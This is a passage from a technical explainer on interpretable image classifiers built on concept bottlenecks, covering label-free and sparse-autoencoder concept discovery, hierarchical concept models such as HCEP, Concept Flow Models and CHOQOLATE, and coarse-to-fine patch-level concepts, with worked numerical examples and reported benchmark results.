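| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The images of shapes produced the worst results, although their concepts include colours and simple forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial renderings differ too much from the models' training images. If so, a word being common in a model's training data is little evidence that the model will apply it reliably to an unusual kind of image, which is a concern for x-rays.

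The high figures for birds need some caution. De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a large general-purpose model, on 293 bird attributes and found that it agreed with the human labels only 69% of the time when it saw 25 images at once, and 74% when it saw one at a time. They attribute part of the gap to noise in the human labels, and their attribute list differs from the one Debole and colleagues used. Grounding DINO's score may also partly reflect the class labels. De Santis and colleagues note that VLG-CBM normally uses the detector to look only for concepts already assigned to the image's class, and Debole and colleagues may have kept that step.

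A model with bad concept labels can still predict the final label well. On the shapes, a label-free model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 for the final label, against 0.99 for a model trained on the reference annotations. A developer who checked only these final-label scores would have thought both models were fine, but for the concepts, their areas under the ROC curve were 0.31 and 0.99. This area is normally the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than an image without it. Random scores would give 0.5, so the 0.31 is doubtful, and the comparison between the models is safer than the number itself.

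Debole and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can't yet replace good expert annotations. Larger models may do better, but they left testing them to later work because of the computation required.

### Features first, names afterwards

The third source of concepts is the inside of a trained network. Individual neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

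A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each entry is present,

h = ReLU( W_Eᵀ(a − b) + b_E ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector,

â = W_Dᵀh + b.

The matrices and the offsets b and b_E are learned. Training minimises the average of

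‖a − â‖² + μ Σⱼ hⱼ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with μ setting the balance.

The second term is a penalty that favours reconstructions with less total activity. Suppose a network has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the offsets. The activation vector (3, 4) is exactly 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, but it is also exactly 5 times the third. The first reconstruction has a total activity of 7 and the other has 5, so the penalty favours using the third entry alone. If that entry stands for "wing", the autoencoder has found one concept in activity that was spread across two neurons.

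Nothing in this training refers to words, however. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) warns that sparsity doesn't guarantee that a feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Its method has three stages:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. One released version expands 512 numbers into 4,096 features.
2. Name each feature. Its dictionary entry is a vector in the space that CLIP's texts also occupy, so the method compares it with the vector of every word in a large vocabulary and takes the closest.
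3. Fit a sparse linear label predictor on the feature activations.

The weak point of a discover-then-name model is the name it gives each concept. In a label-free model, the phrase is chosen first and the score may fail to track it. In a discover-then-name model, the score measures a real feature of CLIP, but the word is a guess about that feature. The method picks the closest word, however bad the match. De Santis and colleagues show a discover-then-name model recognising a bridegroom from "bridal" and "couple", but also from "bejing". It also classifies a melanoma correctly, but the two concepts it lists, "magnesium" and "ted", would be of no use to a dermatologist. These examples come from the developers of a competing method and may not be typical.

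*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, but names each feature by having a multimodal language model (one that accepts images as well as text) summarise the pictures that activate the feature most. A language model then scores the candidate names, and the method keeps those that seem visually identifiable, useful for telling classes apart and free of shortcuts such as the background. A concept such as life-span would presumably be rejected. However, the scores are based on a name's wording, so a name can pass and still be attached to the wrong feature.

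### Extracting concepts from the model to be explained

CLIP may lack the features that a specialised task needs, so De Santis and colleagues train the sparse autoencoder on the activations of the black-box network they want to replace, such as a skin-lesion classifier. They delete features that rarely activate and hardly affect the network's predictions. For each remaining feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for the feature, but is not allowed to use the name of a class. Finally, they merge near-identical names.

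They then have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, and use those labels to train a new concept layer on top of the frozen network. They don't use the feature itself as the concept score because, they argue, a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to, and such hypotheses are hard to verify. The match between a concept's name and its score therefore depends on GPT-4.1's labels, much as it would depend on a crowdworker's. A sparse linear label predictor completes the model.

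In one test on the bird images, GPT-4.1 marked a concept as present in about 20% of the images that lacked it. De Santis and colleagues also tested whether misleading examples would confuse it by replacing five of the 25 reference images it sees for each concept with images of a different concept. The false-positive rate for images of that other concept was 23%, and the difference from the normal rate was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 seems to rely mainly on the concept's name. This limits the harm from misleading examples if the name is right, but if the name is wrong, the new layer learns GPT-4.1's interpretation of it, and the original feature drops out of the model. Some skin-lesion concepts refer to skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the skin around a mole.

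So the finished model explains its own predictions, not those of the network it came from. De Santis told Engineers Ireland that black-box models still outperform it.

Quality depends heavily on the annotating model. When an open-source model replaced GPT-4.1, the concept layer's agreement with its own annotator on new bird images, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 90% to 74%. The open-source model also gave concepts vaguer names, so more of them merged, and the number of bird concepts fell from 278 to 195. GPT-4.1 would have made fewer errors with one image per query, but labelling for ImageNet would then have cost $9,250 instead of $370.

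### Too many concepts to read

The ImageNet version of this model has 2,648 concepts. Stammer and colleagues' label-free and discover-then-name baselines also use large vocabularies, and De Santis and colleagues' label-free model for ImageNet has 4,523 concepts. Users are unlikely to check that many names, let alone the scores behind them. Long lists also contain near-duplicates. In De Santis and colleagues' wedding photograph, "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" adds 4.07 to the total for "bridegroom", and "wedding dress bodice and upper skirt" adds 1.27. If a user sets the first to zero because she sees no bride, the second still adds to the total. Once there are about half as many concepts as activations beneath them, a label predictor without a sparsity limit can largely reconstruct those activations, whatever the concepts are called.

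One remedy is to limit the number of concepts behind each prediction. De Santis and colleagues add up the absolute contributions from largest to smallest and count how many concepts are needed to reach 95% of the total. In their great grey shrike example, the five listed contributions are 4.64 for a black mask across the eyes, then 1.75, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.23. The top three cover 94% of the total and the top four cover 97%, so the count is four. They tune the label predictor until the average count over images and classes is five. (Engineers Ireland describes this as a limit of five per prediction, but an individual image can need more.) This shortens each explanation, but the vocabulary stays large, with the ImageNet model still giving non-zero weights to 2,572 concepts.

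AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues' method, shortens the vocabulary itself. It starts with 8,192 unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder and a teacher, a black-box classifier on the same frozen network. It then builds a student, the future label predictor, by adding one feature per round:

1. Approximate the teacher's outputs with a weighted sum of the features chosen so far, plus a constant. The residual R is what this sum fails to explain.
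2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the patches that influence the teacher but not the student.
3. Shortlist features that are active in those patches, score them, add the best one and retrain the student.

With cⱼ as the list of feature j's activations over all images, the score is

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖.

Suppose there are four images and one output, with residuals −1, −1, 1 and 1. A feature with activations (0, 0, 1, 1) scores 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. One with activations (0, 0, 5, 0) scores 5/5 = 1, because dividing by the size of the activations removes the advantage of larger values. A feature that is equally active on every image scores 0. On a set of ten everyday object classes, the 11th round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added the concept of small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

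Selection stops when the student is close enough to the teacher or no longer improves. It kept 34 concepts for the ten object classes and 166 for 102 kinds of flower, and the student's accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the teacher's. The method reduced the number of concepts least on the only medical images tested, where it kept 447 for seven types of skin lesion, about half of the features active on that dataset. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher.

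AnyBottle also varies the number of concepts by image. During the final training, it repeatedly picks a random length l and sets every concept after the l-th to zero, so the label predictor learns to work with any initial part of the list. At test time, it can add concepts in order of discovery and stop when its confidence in one class passes a threshold. An image of a gorilla needed two active concepts to pass 90% and one of a boxer dog needed three, while a difficult image of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%. Because the stopping rule depends only on confidence, a confident mistake will also come with a short explanation.

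Naming comes last, when few enough features remain for a more demanding procedure. An automated agent can generate or edit images to test, for example, whether a feature responds to colour or to shape. The agent still makes mistakes, such as naming one feature after a petrol-station fuel nozzle when several of the images that activate it seem to show chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person review every name, which is feasible for 34 concepts.

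AnyBottle picks features because they reproduce the teacher's outputs, so if the teacher relies on a hospital's metal markers, AnyBottle is likely to pick a feature for those markers. The feature's name might be accurate, so a reviewer should check whether each feature is relevant as well as whether its name is right. In this case, it would take someone who knows about x-rays to see that the feature should not be there.

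## Kinds of concept hierarchy, and models built on a taxonomy

A flat list of concepts leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. If the list contains both "bear" and "polar bear", the model scores them separately and can rate "polar bear" high and "bear" low for the same photograph. Several recent models arrange their concepts in a hierarchy, but researchers use "hierarchy" for at least four different relations.

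| Relation | Example | Does the lower item's presence imply the higher one's? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind-of | cat, mammal, animal | Yes, by definition |
| Part-of or attribute-of | tusk, elephant | No, since walruses have tusks too |
| Image scale | patch, whole image | For objects, yes, but a green patch doesn't make a green image |
| Level of the label | border collie, dog | Yes for correct labels, but two classifiers can contradict each other |

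The coarse-to-fine model, for example, uses image scale, with one set of concepts for the whole image and another for its patches.

The kind-of relation comes with a consistency rule: whenever a concept is present, its parent is present too. With 1 for present and 0 for absent,

c_child ≤ c_parent.

So if the parent is absent, all its children are too. But a parent can be present without any particular child, since an animal need not be a cat.

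Inconsistent concept scores can confuse a clinician who is assessing a skin lesion. Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and often see a pigment network, a mesh of brown lines. If the lines are uneven in thickness, colour or spacing, they call the network atypical and treat it as a warning sign of melanoma. An atypical pigment network is a kind of pigment network, so a lesion can't have the first without the second. Suppose a model scores "atypical pigment network" at 0.8 and "pigment network" at 0.1. The clinician can't tell whether the model detected a network. If she finds none and sets "pigment network" to 0, the 0.8 still counts towards melanoma. A model that applied the rule would set "atypical pigment network" to 0 as well. If she confirmed an atypical network, it would set both scores to 1. If she confirmed only a network, it would leave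 the "atypical" score unchanged, because the network might be typical.

The same rule causes errors when the hierarchy records attributes. Melanomas often have atypical pigment networks, so a developer might file "atypical pigment network" under "melanoma". The rule would then infer melanoma from every atypical network, although benign moles can have them too. And if the clinician ruled out melanoma, the rule would mark the atypical network as absent, even though she had correctly observed it. Physical parts cause similar problems, since a photograph can show a tusk without an elephant, or an elephant whose tusks are out of view.

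### Sparse coding with a flat dictionary

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, build a model around the kind-of relation. Their method, HCEP, extends sparse coding, which writes an image's vector x as a weighted sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the dictionary D here is a fixed set of concept vectors whose names are known from the start, such as CLIP's vectors for a list of phrases. The aim is to find weights z that minimise

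‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises every extra concept.

Trying all combinations of concepts would take far too long. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a common shortcut that picks one entry at a time:

1. Start with a residual r equal to x.
2. Add the entry with the highest absolute cosine similarity to r.
3. Recompute the weights of all the entries chosen so far to fit x as closely as possible.
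4. Set r to whatever the fit leaves unexplained. Return to step 2 until r is small or the explanation has reached its maximum length.

The chosen entries are the concepts, and a linear label predictor turns their weights into a class. This search treats all entries alike, so it can choose both "animal" and "vehicle" for a picture of a cat. The objective does not penalize this choice if the sum fits.

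### A dictionary of differences

HCEP starts from a tree of categories. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues use WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific meanings, with 14 levels for these classes. The vector for each class is the average of CLIP's vectors for its training images, and the vector for each broader category is the average of its children's. Write a(j) for the vector of category j. The dictionary contains the step from each parent to its child:

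d(j) = a(j) − a(parent of j).

The root's vector is 0, so the entry for a top-level category is simply that category's vector.

If the dictionary held the category vectors themselves, the sparsest explanation of a cat picture would be the single entry "cat". With differences, the explanation has to pass through every level:

a(cat) = a(animal) + [a(mammal) − a(animal)] + [a(cat) − a(mammal)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so an ideal cat image has a weight of 1 on each step of its path and 0 everywhere else. Real images are noisier, so their weights differ from 1.

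The geometry should also satisfy an orthogonality condition:

(a(child) − a(parent)) · a(parent) = 0.

A step to a more specific category is then at right angles to the parent, so it adds detail without changing the part of the vector that represents the parent. The descendants of each category should also lie in a narrow cone around it, and the cones of sibling categories should not overlap. If each set of siblings is also evenly spaced, a tree with L levels and b children per category needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions. WordNet, with 14 levels and up to 25 children per category, needs at least 14 + 25 − 1 = 38 dimensions, and the CLIP vectors have 768.

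On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found that most branches were tight and well separated. The cosine similarities between parents and the steps to their children were close to zero, while those for random pairings were significantly higher. The near-zero values follow partly from the construction. Each parent is the average of its children, so the steps from it add up to zero. Their dot products with the parent must therefore average zero for any set of images, and only the spread of the individual values around zero is evidence.

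The search goes down the tree one level at a time. Once it has chosen "animal", it considers only the children of "animal". Nguyen and colleagues show that limiting the candidates this way helps if the path is correct so far, because there are fewer wrong entries to choose from. But a wrong choice near the top would make every choice below it wrong, so HCEP keeps several partial paths (32 for ImageNet), extends each of them and retains those with the smallest residuals.

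### A cat explained by a truck

In this invented example, animal, mammal and cat form a path of three nodes, and vehicle and truck form a second branch.

| Category | Vector | Dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Mammal | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Cat | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Vehicle | (0, 3, −3) | (0, 3, −3) |
| Truck | (0, 4, −2) | (0, 1, 1) |

Every step is at right angles to its parent. Now take an ideal cat image, x = (4, 2, 1).

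Flat matching pursuit starts well by choosing "animal", which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with x. This leaves a residual of (0, 2, 1). The mammal entry has a similarity of 0.89 with that residual, but the truck entry has 0.95, so the search chooses "truck". The best fit gives it a weight of 1.5 and leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5), which points exactly along "vehicle". The final explanation is

x = 1 × animal + 1.5 × truck + ⅙ × vehicle,

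where the names stand for dictionary entries. It uses three concepts and fits perfectly. The correct explanation also uses three concepts and fits perfectly, so the objective can't distinguish between them. A label predictor could even learn that this combination means "cat" and get the label right.

HCEP also starts with "animal", since "vehicle" has a similarity of only 0.15 with x. After that it can only move to "mammal" and then to "cat", each with a weight of 1.

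### How well the paths match

Nguyen and colleagues measure precision, the share of the model's chosen entries that lie on the correct path, and recall, the share of the correct path that the model finds. The truck explanation would score one third on both measures even with the right label, while the explanation "animal, mammal, dog" would score two thirds with the wrong label.

They tested HCEP on ImageNet, on ImageNette (a ten-class subset of it) and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. WordNet supplied the tree for the first two, and a language model generated one for CIFAR-100. The rivals included flat matching pursuit, an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a simpler search that moves to the nearest category at each level. HCEP had the highest precision and recall of the interpretable methods on all three datasets. Its classification accuracy was comparable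 to theirs when training images were plentiful. (The paper presents these comparisons as graphs, without listing the values.)

When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of training images per ImageNet class, including a test with 25, HCEP led the interpretable methods on all three measures, including accuracy. They attribute this to the fact that HCEP only averages the images of each class, while a concept bottleneck model has to learn a classifier for every concept. The gains in precision and recall were similar when they replaced CLIP with SigLIP, another vision-language model. Widening the search from one path to 32 improved precision and increased running time only modestly.

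These scores don't show that the concepts are visible in the images, because the "correct" path comes from the image's class and is the same for every cat, as with the majority-vote labels for birds. The path also ends with the class itself, so once the search has reached "cat", the label is almost determined. Broader concepts on the path, such as "mammal", give little help to a user who doubts the label.

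A description of each step would be more useful, and Nguyen and colleagues offer an optional way to get one. They find the phrases closest to a difference vector and have GPT-5 summarise them. For the step from "bear" to "polar bear", GPT-5 wrote "thick matte white fur blending with snow", a property a person can check. However, the ten phrases it summarised included "white cue ball", and the prompt included both category names, so the description may come as much from GPT-5's prior knowledge of polar bears as from the vector.

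### Two objects, one path

HCEP assumes that the concepts in an image form one path from the root, which isn't true of a photograph of a cat on a truck. If the photograph's vector is the average of the two category vectors, (2, 3, −0.5), "vehicle" has a similarity of 0.68 and "animal" has 0.55, so a search that keeps one path ends at "truck". A search that keeps two paths ends at "cat", because the three entries on that path can fit any vector in three dimensions. The restriction to one path, which kept "truck" out of the cat's explanation, here omits an object that is in the image. A flat search could return concepts from both branches.

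This could be a serious problem in medicine. A chest x-ray can show both pneumonia and a broken rib, and a model that returns one path would report at most one of them. Even a skin lesion with a single diagnosis can have both a pigment network and irregular dots, and neither is a kind of the other. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ready-made hierarchies exist for radiology and skin lesions, but they didn't test HCEP on medical images. The method might work with a hierarchy of diagnoses if each image had exactly one diagnosis, but a hierarchy of findings would need a search that can return several paths.

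They do discuss unusual inputs, such as an image of a three-legged cat. It should still be closest to the cat path, and a large residual could flag it as odd. A large residual might also flag some images with two objects, although the wider search in the example above leaves no residual. They also warn that errors in the tree can produce incorrect explanation paths.

### Levels in the labels as well

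*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) predicts two labels for each image, a general one such as "dog" and a specific one such as "border collie". Each label has its own list of concepts. The idea is that people usually recognise a dog before they work out its breed, so an explanation should follow the same order.

GPT-4 sorts the classes into groups if the dataset doesn't include any. It sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 groups and the 200 bird species into 70. Xie and colleagues stop at two levels because the typical features of "animal", such as breathing, are hard to see in a photograph, and the concepts for an intermediate group such as "canine" would be much like those for "dog".

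Both concept layers learn to match CLIP's scores, as in a label-free model, and two penalties link the levels. One compares the layers' saliency maps, to encourage both layers to use the same region of the image. The other penalises combinations of labels that contradict the class hierarchy, such as "golden retriever" with "cat". However, the model doesn't encode links between individual general and specific concepts, such as "black and white fur" being a kind of "fur", so the consistency rule can't use one score to correct the other.

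Xie and colleagues' model predicted the specific label correctly for 75.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 72.0% for the label-free model on the same type of network. For the birds, the figures were 75.4% and 74.3%. The number of concepts doesn't explain the improvement, because giving the label-free model as many concepts as their model has across both levels raised its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on either dataset. But a more recent flat model reached 75.3% on ImageNet, so any benefit from the hierarchy appears small.

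The two levels also contradict each other fairly often. On ImageNet, the specific label belonged to the predicted general category for 84.4% of images, up from 80.8% without the penalty on contradictory labels. Almost one image in six therefore still received contradictory labels, like "golden retriever" and "cat". The general classifier was right for 81.5% of images, but the specific label fell in the correct general category for 87.8%, so looking up the specific label's category is more accurate than using the classifier built to predict it.

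When a user corrects the general label, the model can restrict the specific label to classes within that general class. Applying this restriction automatically would remove the contradictions, but it would also rule out the correct specific class whenever the general classifier was wrong.

Xie and colleagues asked 50 online participants to rate explanations of 35 ImageNet images on a scale from 1 to 5. Their model's explanations averaged 3.39 for helping people understand the classification and 3.38 for apparent accuracy, compared with 2.85 and 2.84 for the label-free model's. Participants evidently preferred the two-level explanations, but these questions didn't test whether people could use the explanations to spot a mistake.

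### A bottleneck at every fork

An earlier supervised model, by Pittino, Dimitrievska and Heer (2023), sorted concepts into several categories but combined all of them for the final classification. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) keeps groups of concepts separate by arranging the classes in a tree and putting a small concept bottleneck at every fork. Concepts about vehicles can help to choose between cars and trucks without affecting the choice between cats and dogs.

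Wang and Paschke build the tree without annotation. They average CLIP's vectors for each class, repeatedly merge the closest groups, and remove forks whose branches are hard to separate. A language model names the groups and writes candidate concepts. At each fork, a sparse classifier then selects the concepts that best distinguish the classes.

A linear layer turns the concept scores at each fork into a probability for each branch. The score for a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned correction. For a photograph of bowling, the model gave 99.99% to "Sports and Athletic Events" at the first fork and 99.91% to "bowling" at the second, so the path's probability was 99.90%. When the model misclassifies an image, a user can look for the fork where it was uncertain. For example, the model labelled a photograph of a reel as a parking meter, and its probabilities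 at the second fork were split 69% to 31%.

Wang and Paschke built the tree mainly to make the concepts' names matter, whereas the label-free model worked almost as well with random strings. The table compares a Concept Flow Model with LaBo, a flat model that also gets its concepts from a language model. It also shows the accuracy of flat and tree models that used random phrases from a dictionary. The numbers in brackets are the average number of concepts contributing to each class.

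| Dataset | LaBo | Flat, random phrases | Concept Flow | Concept Flow, random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 90.9% (58) | 89.2% | 91.6% (7) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% (184) | 68.5% | 72.3% (55) | 62.0% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 84.6% (191) | 79.2% | 84.6% (46) | 72.8% |
| CUB (birds) | 65.1% (358) | 52.2% | 65.7% (109) | 47.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 69.9% (369) | 68.8% | 70.8% (92) | 64.9% |

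The tree matches the flat model's accuracy with far fewer concepts per class, and it loses more accuracy when the concepts are meaningless. But on TinyImageNet it keeps about 92% of its accuracy with random phrases, so most of that accuracy doesn't depend on meaningful concepts. The tree also uses an average of 109 concepts per bird species, which is too many to read. These trees had only four forks each, so every fork needed a long list of concepts.

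The protection against random phrases comes from the small size of each bottleneck. With 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88% with one fork and 54% with nine. When Wang and Paschke gave every fork as many random phrases as the flat model had in total, the hierarchical and flat models performed about equally well. Adding forks also lowers accuracy with real concepts, because each fork gets fewer of them and mistakes accumulate along the path.

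A tree based on visual similarity works better than an arbitrary one, with accuracy on the birds of 65.8% for the CLIP tree and 60.4% for a random tree. But the model can take the correct path through the tree while relying on wrong concepts. For a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, the concepts behind one of the upper forks included "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because the class name contains the word "clean". The final fork correctly used "weight plates visible on barbell". Wang and Paschke expect such errors to be worse for medical images, which differ from the web images that CLIP learned from. They also acknowledge that a fixed tree won't suit tasks whose categories overlap.

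### Groups that form during training

The models above fix their levels before they learn to predict labels. Concept splitting, from *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, instead looks for finer concepts within those a model has already learned. CHOQOLATE combines existing concepts into groups as it trains. Kazmierczak and colleagues use the correlations between CLIP's scores for related concepts by letting the model merge those concepts.

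CHOQOLATE puts a small layer of nodes between the concepts and the classes, usually eight of them. Each node combines the concept scores u₁, u₂ and so on with a 2-additive Choquet integral, a type of average that also takes pairs of scores into account:

C(u) = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ + Σ_{j<l} [ bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ) ].

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts score high, and the maximum is high if either does. Suppose a node uses "ear", with a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.4, and "tail", with a score of 0.3 and a weight of 0.1. If the minimum has a weight of 0.1 and the maximum a weight of 0.4, the output is 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.78. A concept's overall importance, its Shapley value, is its own weight plus half the minimum and maximum weights of every pair it belongs to. Here that is 0.65 for "ear" and 0.35 for "tail". A second layer of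 the same kind turns the node outputs into class scores.

No one tells the model which concepts belong together. Kazmierczak and colleagues explain the grouping by analysing a single layer, where the gradient for each term's weight is proportional to

(prediction error) × (current weight) × (term's value − node's output).

A term's weight changes quickly if it is already large and hardly changes if it is tiny. On COCO, where the task was to recognise the type of place from 80 kinds of object, "train" gained weight first in one node and "frisbee" in another. Concepts related to these then gained weight, and the weights of unrelated ones fell to zero. On a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, one node grouped "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another grouped "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine".

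These groups don't follow any of the four relations in the table at the start. Ear and muzzle are grouped because CLIP's scores for them are correlated and the combination helps to predict the label, not because one is a kind or part of the other. A high value for the node suggests that the image shows a furry animal, but it doesn't establish that an ear is visible.

When every method used eight nodes, CHOQOLATE reached 68.9% accuracy on architectural styles, against 58.1% for the best rival, and 64.2% on COCO, against 56.9%. It was slightly behind the best rival on the cats, dogs and cars (95.1% against 96.7%) and on the birds (34.2% against 35.8%). The bird result is uncertain, because a separate experiment in the same paper gives 54.6% for the same 200 species with what the paper describes as the standard configuration. Both figures are low, as expected when only eight numbers are used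 to distinguish 200 species. In the separate experiment, accuracy was 88.5% with 20 species.

CHOQOLATE's nodes relied on fewer concepts than those of any rival model on all four datasets. However, the number of weights in each node is the square of the number of concepts, or 51,076 for the 226 bird concepts. And because the weights can't be negative, explanations can't include the absence of a feature, such as the lack of ears in a photograph of a car.

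A user can delete a concept from every node of a trained model without retraining it. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images pair a type of bird with its usual background. Deleting the background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 46.5% to 68.3%, although the result varied widely between runs. The user has to know which concepts to delete, including correlated ones such as "boat" when removing "water".

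## Concepts for the whole image and for its patches

A model that has grouped "ear" with other features of furry animals may give "ear" a high score when no ear is in the picture. *Hierarchical Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) describes the same problem with an elephant. A typical concept bottleneck model scores every concept from one representation of the whole image. If that representation strongly matches an elephant, the scores for tusks and wrinkled skin rise, even if the tusks are out of view. For the same reason, the model can miss small details that have little to do with the main object.

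They solve this by scoring broad concepts on the whole image and detailed concepts on patches, which are rectangles cut from it. They first called the design a "concept pyramid scheme", then renamed it the coarse-to-fine CBM in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024), the version they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

### Switching concepts on and off

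The coarse-to-fine model extends a single-level model from *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023). CLIP gives every concept on the list a similarity score for every image, so thousands of concepts could contribute to one prediction. A label-free model reduces this number with a sparse label predictor, but all images of a class then have to share one short list. The single-level model chooses concepts separately for each image. Every concept gets an indicator z, which is 1 if the concept is on and 0 if it is off:

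score of class c = Σⱼ w_cj · zⱼ · sⱼ,

where sⱼ is CLIP's similarity between the image and concept j, and w_cj is a learned weight. A second learned layer computes the probability that each indicator is on from the image's CLIP vector e:

P(zⱼ = 1) = σ(vⱼ · e),

where vⱼ is learned and σ is the logistic function. The model then draws each indicator at random with that probability.

Training minimises the label error plus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each indicator's probability and a small target, α. Panousis and colleagues set both α and β to 0.0001. With these values, an indicator with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.0008 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds almost nothing. A hundred concepts at 0.9 would add about 0.08, but the total loss would still fall if they raised the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.98.

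On the bird photographs, this model reached 79.5% accuracy with an average of 13.4% of its 211 concepts active, or about 28 per image. Without indicators, it reached 75.1%. On ImageNet, it reached 79.3% with about 7% of 4,505 concepts active, which is over 300 per image and far more than a user would read.

An indicator can switch off a concept that CLIP scored too high, but it can't restore one that CLIP missed, because multiplying a similarity of 0 by 1 still gives 0. Panousis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Another problem is that the training loss doesn't measure whether a concept is visible, so the indicator for "striped wing" learns to be on whenever that helps to predict the label.

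### Adding the patches

The coarse-to-fine model has H high-level concepts for the whole image and a separate list of low-level concepts for the patches. It works as follows:

1. Compare the whole image with the high-level concepts and draw an indicator z_h for each, as in the single-level model. A linear layer predicts the label from the concepts that are on.
2. Cut the image into patches that don't overlap, and give each patch to CLIP as if it were a separate image. This produces a similarity s_pl for each patch p and low-level concept l, and an indicator z_pl computed from the patch's own vector.
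3. Look up which low-level concepts belong to the active high-level ones. A fixed table B has B_lh = 1 if concept l describes concept h, and 0 otherwise. The mask for concept l is m_l = (1/H) Σ_h B_lh z_h.
4. Compute a second set of class scores from the patches: score of class c = max_p Σ_l w_cl · m_l · z_pl · s_pl.

In Panousis and colleagues' example, "cat" has the low-level concepts fur, paws and tail, but not bricks or eggs. If "cat" is the only active high-level concept, the mask is zero for bricks and eggs, so they can't affect the patch-level prediction. Both levels predict the same label, unlike in Xie and colleagues' model.

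The two levels train together on

ε L_high + (1 − ε) L_low + β × (divergences for all indicators),

where L_high and L_low are the label errors at the two levels and ε sets the balance between them. An on/off draw jumps between 0 and 1, which gives training no gradient to follow. The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces it with a smooth approximation. It takes the logarithm of the indicator's odds, adds random noise, divides by a temperature of 0.1 and applies the logistic function. Dividing by 0.1 pushes most results close to 0 or 1. For example, if the log-odds plus noise is 0.4, the result is σ(4) = 0.98.

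After training, when no gradient is needed, the 2023 version draws the indicators at random, while the 2024 version counts an indicator as on if its probability exceeds 0.05. This threshold is low, so a concept with a probability of 0.06 counts as on even though a random draw would switch it off 94% of the time.

### An elephant beside a truck

Suppose a photograph shows an elephant with its tusks out of view and a truck parked behind it. The high-level concepts are "elephant", "walrus" and "truck", and only "elephant" is on. The table B assigns ears, skin and tusks to "elephant", so each of them has a mask of 1/3. Wheels belong only to "truck", which is off, so their mask is 0.

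| Low-level concept | Mask | Weight for "elephant" | Patch with the head | Patch with the flank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ears | 1/3 | 30 | 0.30, on | 0.18, off |
| Wrinkled skin | 1/3 | 20 | 0.25, on | 0.28, on |
| Tusks | 1/3 | 30 | 0.24, off | 0.15, off |
| Wheels | 0 | −10 | 0.12, off | 0.30, on |

The head patch gives "elephant" a score of (30 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.25)/3 = 4.67, and the flank patch gives it (20 × 0.28)/3 = 1.87. The maximum is 4.67, so the explanation consists of the ears and skin in the head patch. The mask allowed tusks, but no patch activated them, which is how the model is supposed to avoid reporting tusks that aren't visible.

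But it might not work, because tusks are good evidence for an elephant, and training could make the indicator switch on for any patch that resembles an elephant's head. Here that would raise the score by 2.4, and the original error would reappear within a patch.

The mask also removes the wheels, which are in the picture, because the high level didn't switch on "truck". Taking the maximum also limits the model, because each class gets its score from a single patch, so ears in one patch and a tail in another can never count together.

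### What the link does to accuracy

Panousis and colleagues tested the model on the birds, on ImageNet and on SUN, which contains photographs of 717 types of scene. The table shows the results from the 2023 version, which cut each image into nine patches. The numbers in brackets are the average share of concepts that were on.

| Model | CUB (birds) | SUN (scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP vector of the whole image, no concepts | 81.9% | 65.8% | 79.4% |
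| CLIP vectors of the patches, no concepts | 47.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Whole image, all concepts | 80.3% | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| Patches, all concepts | 39.1% | 37.0% | 49.2% |
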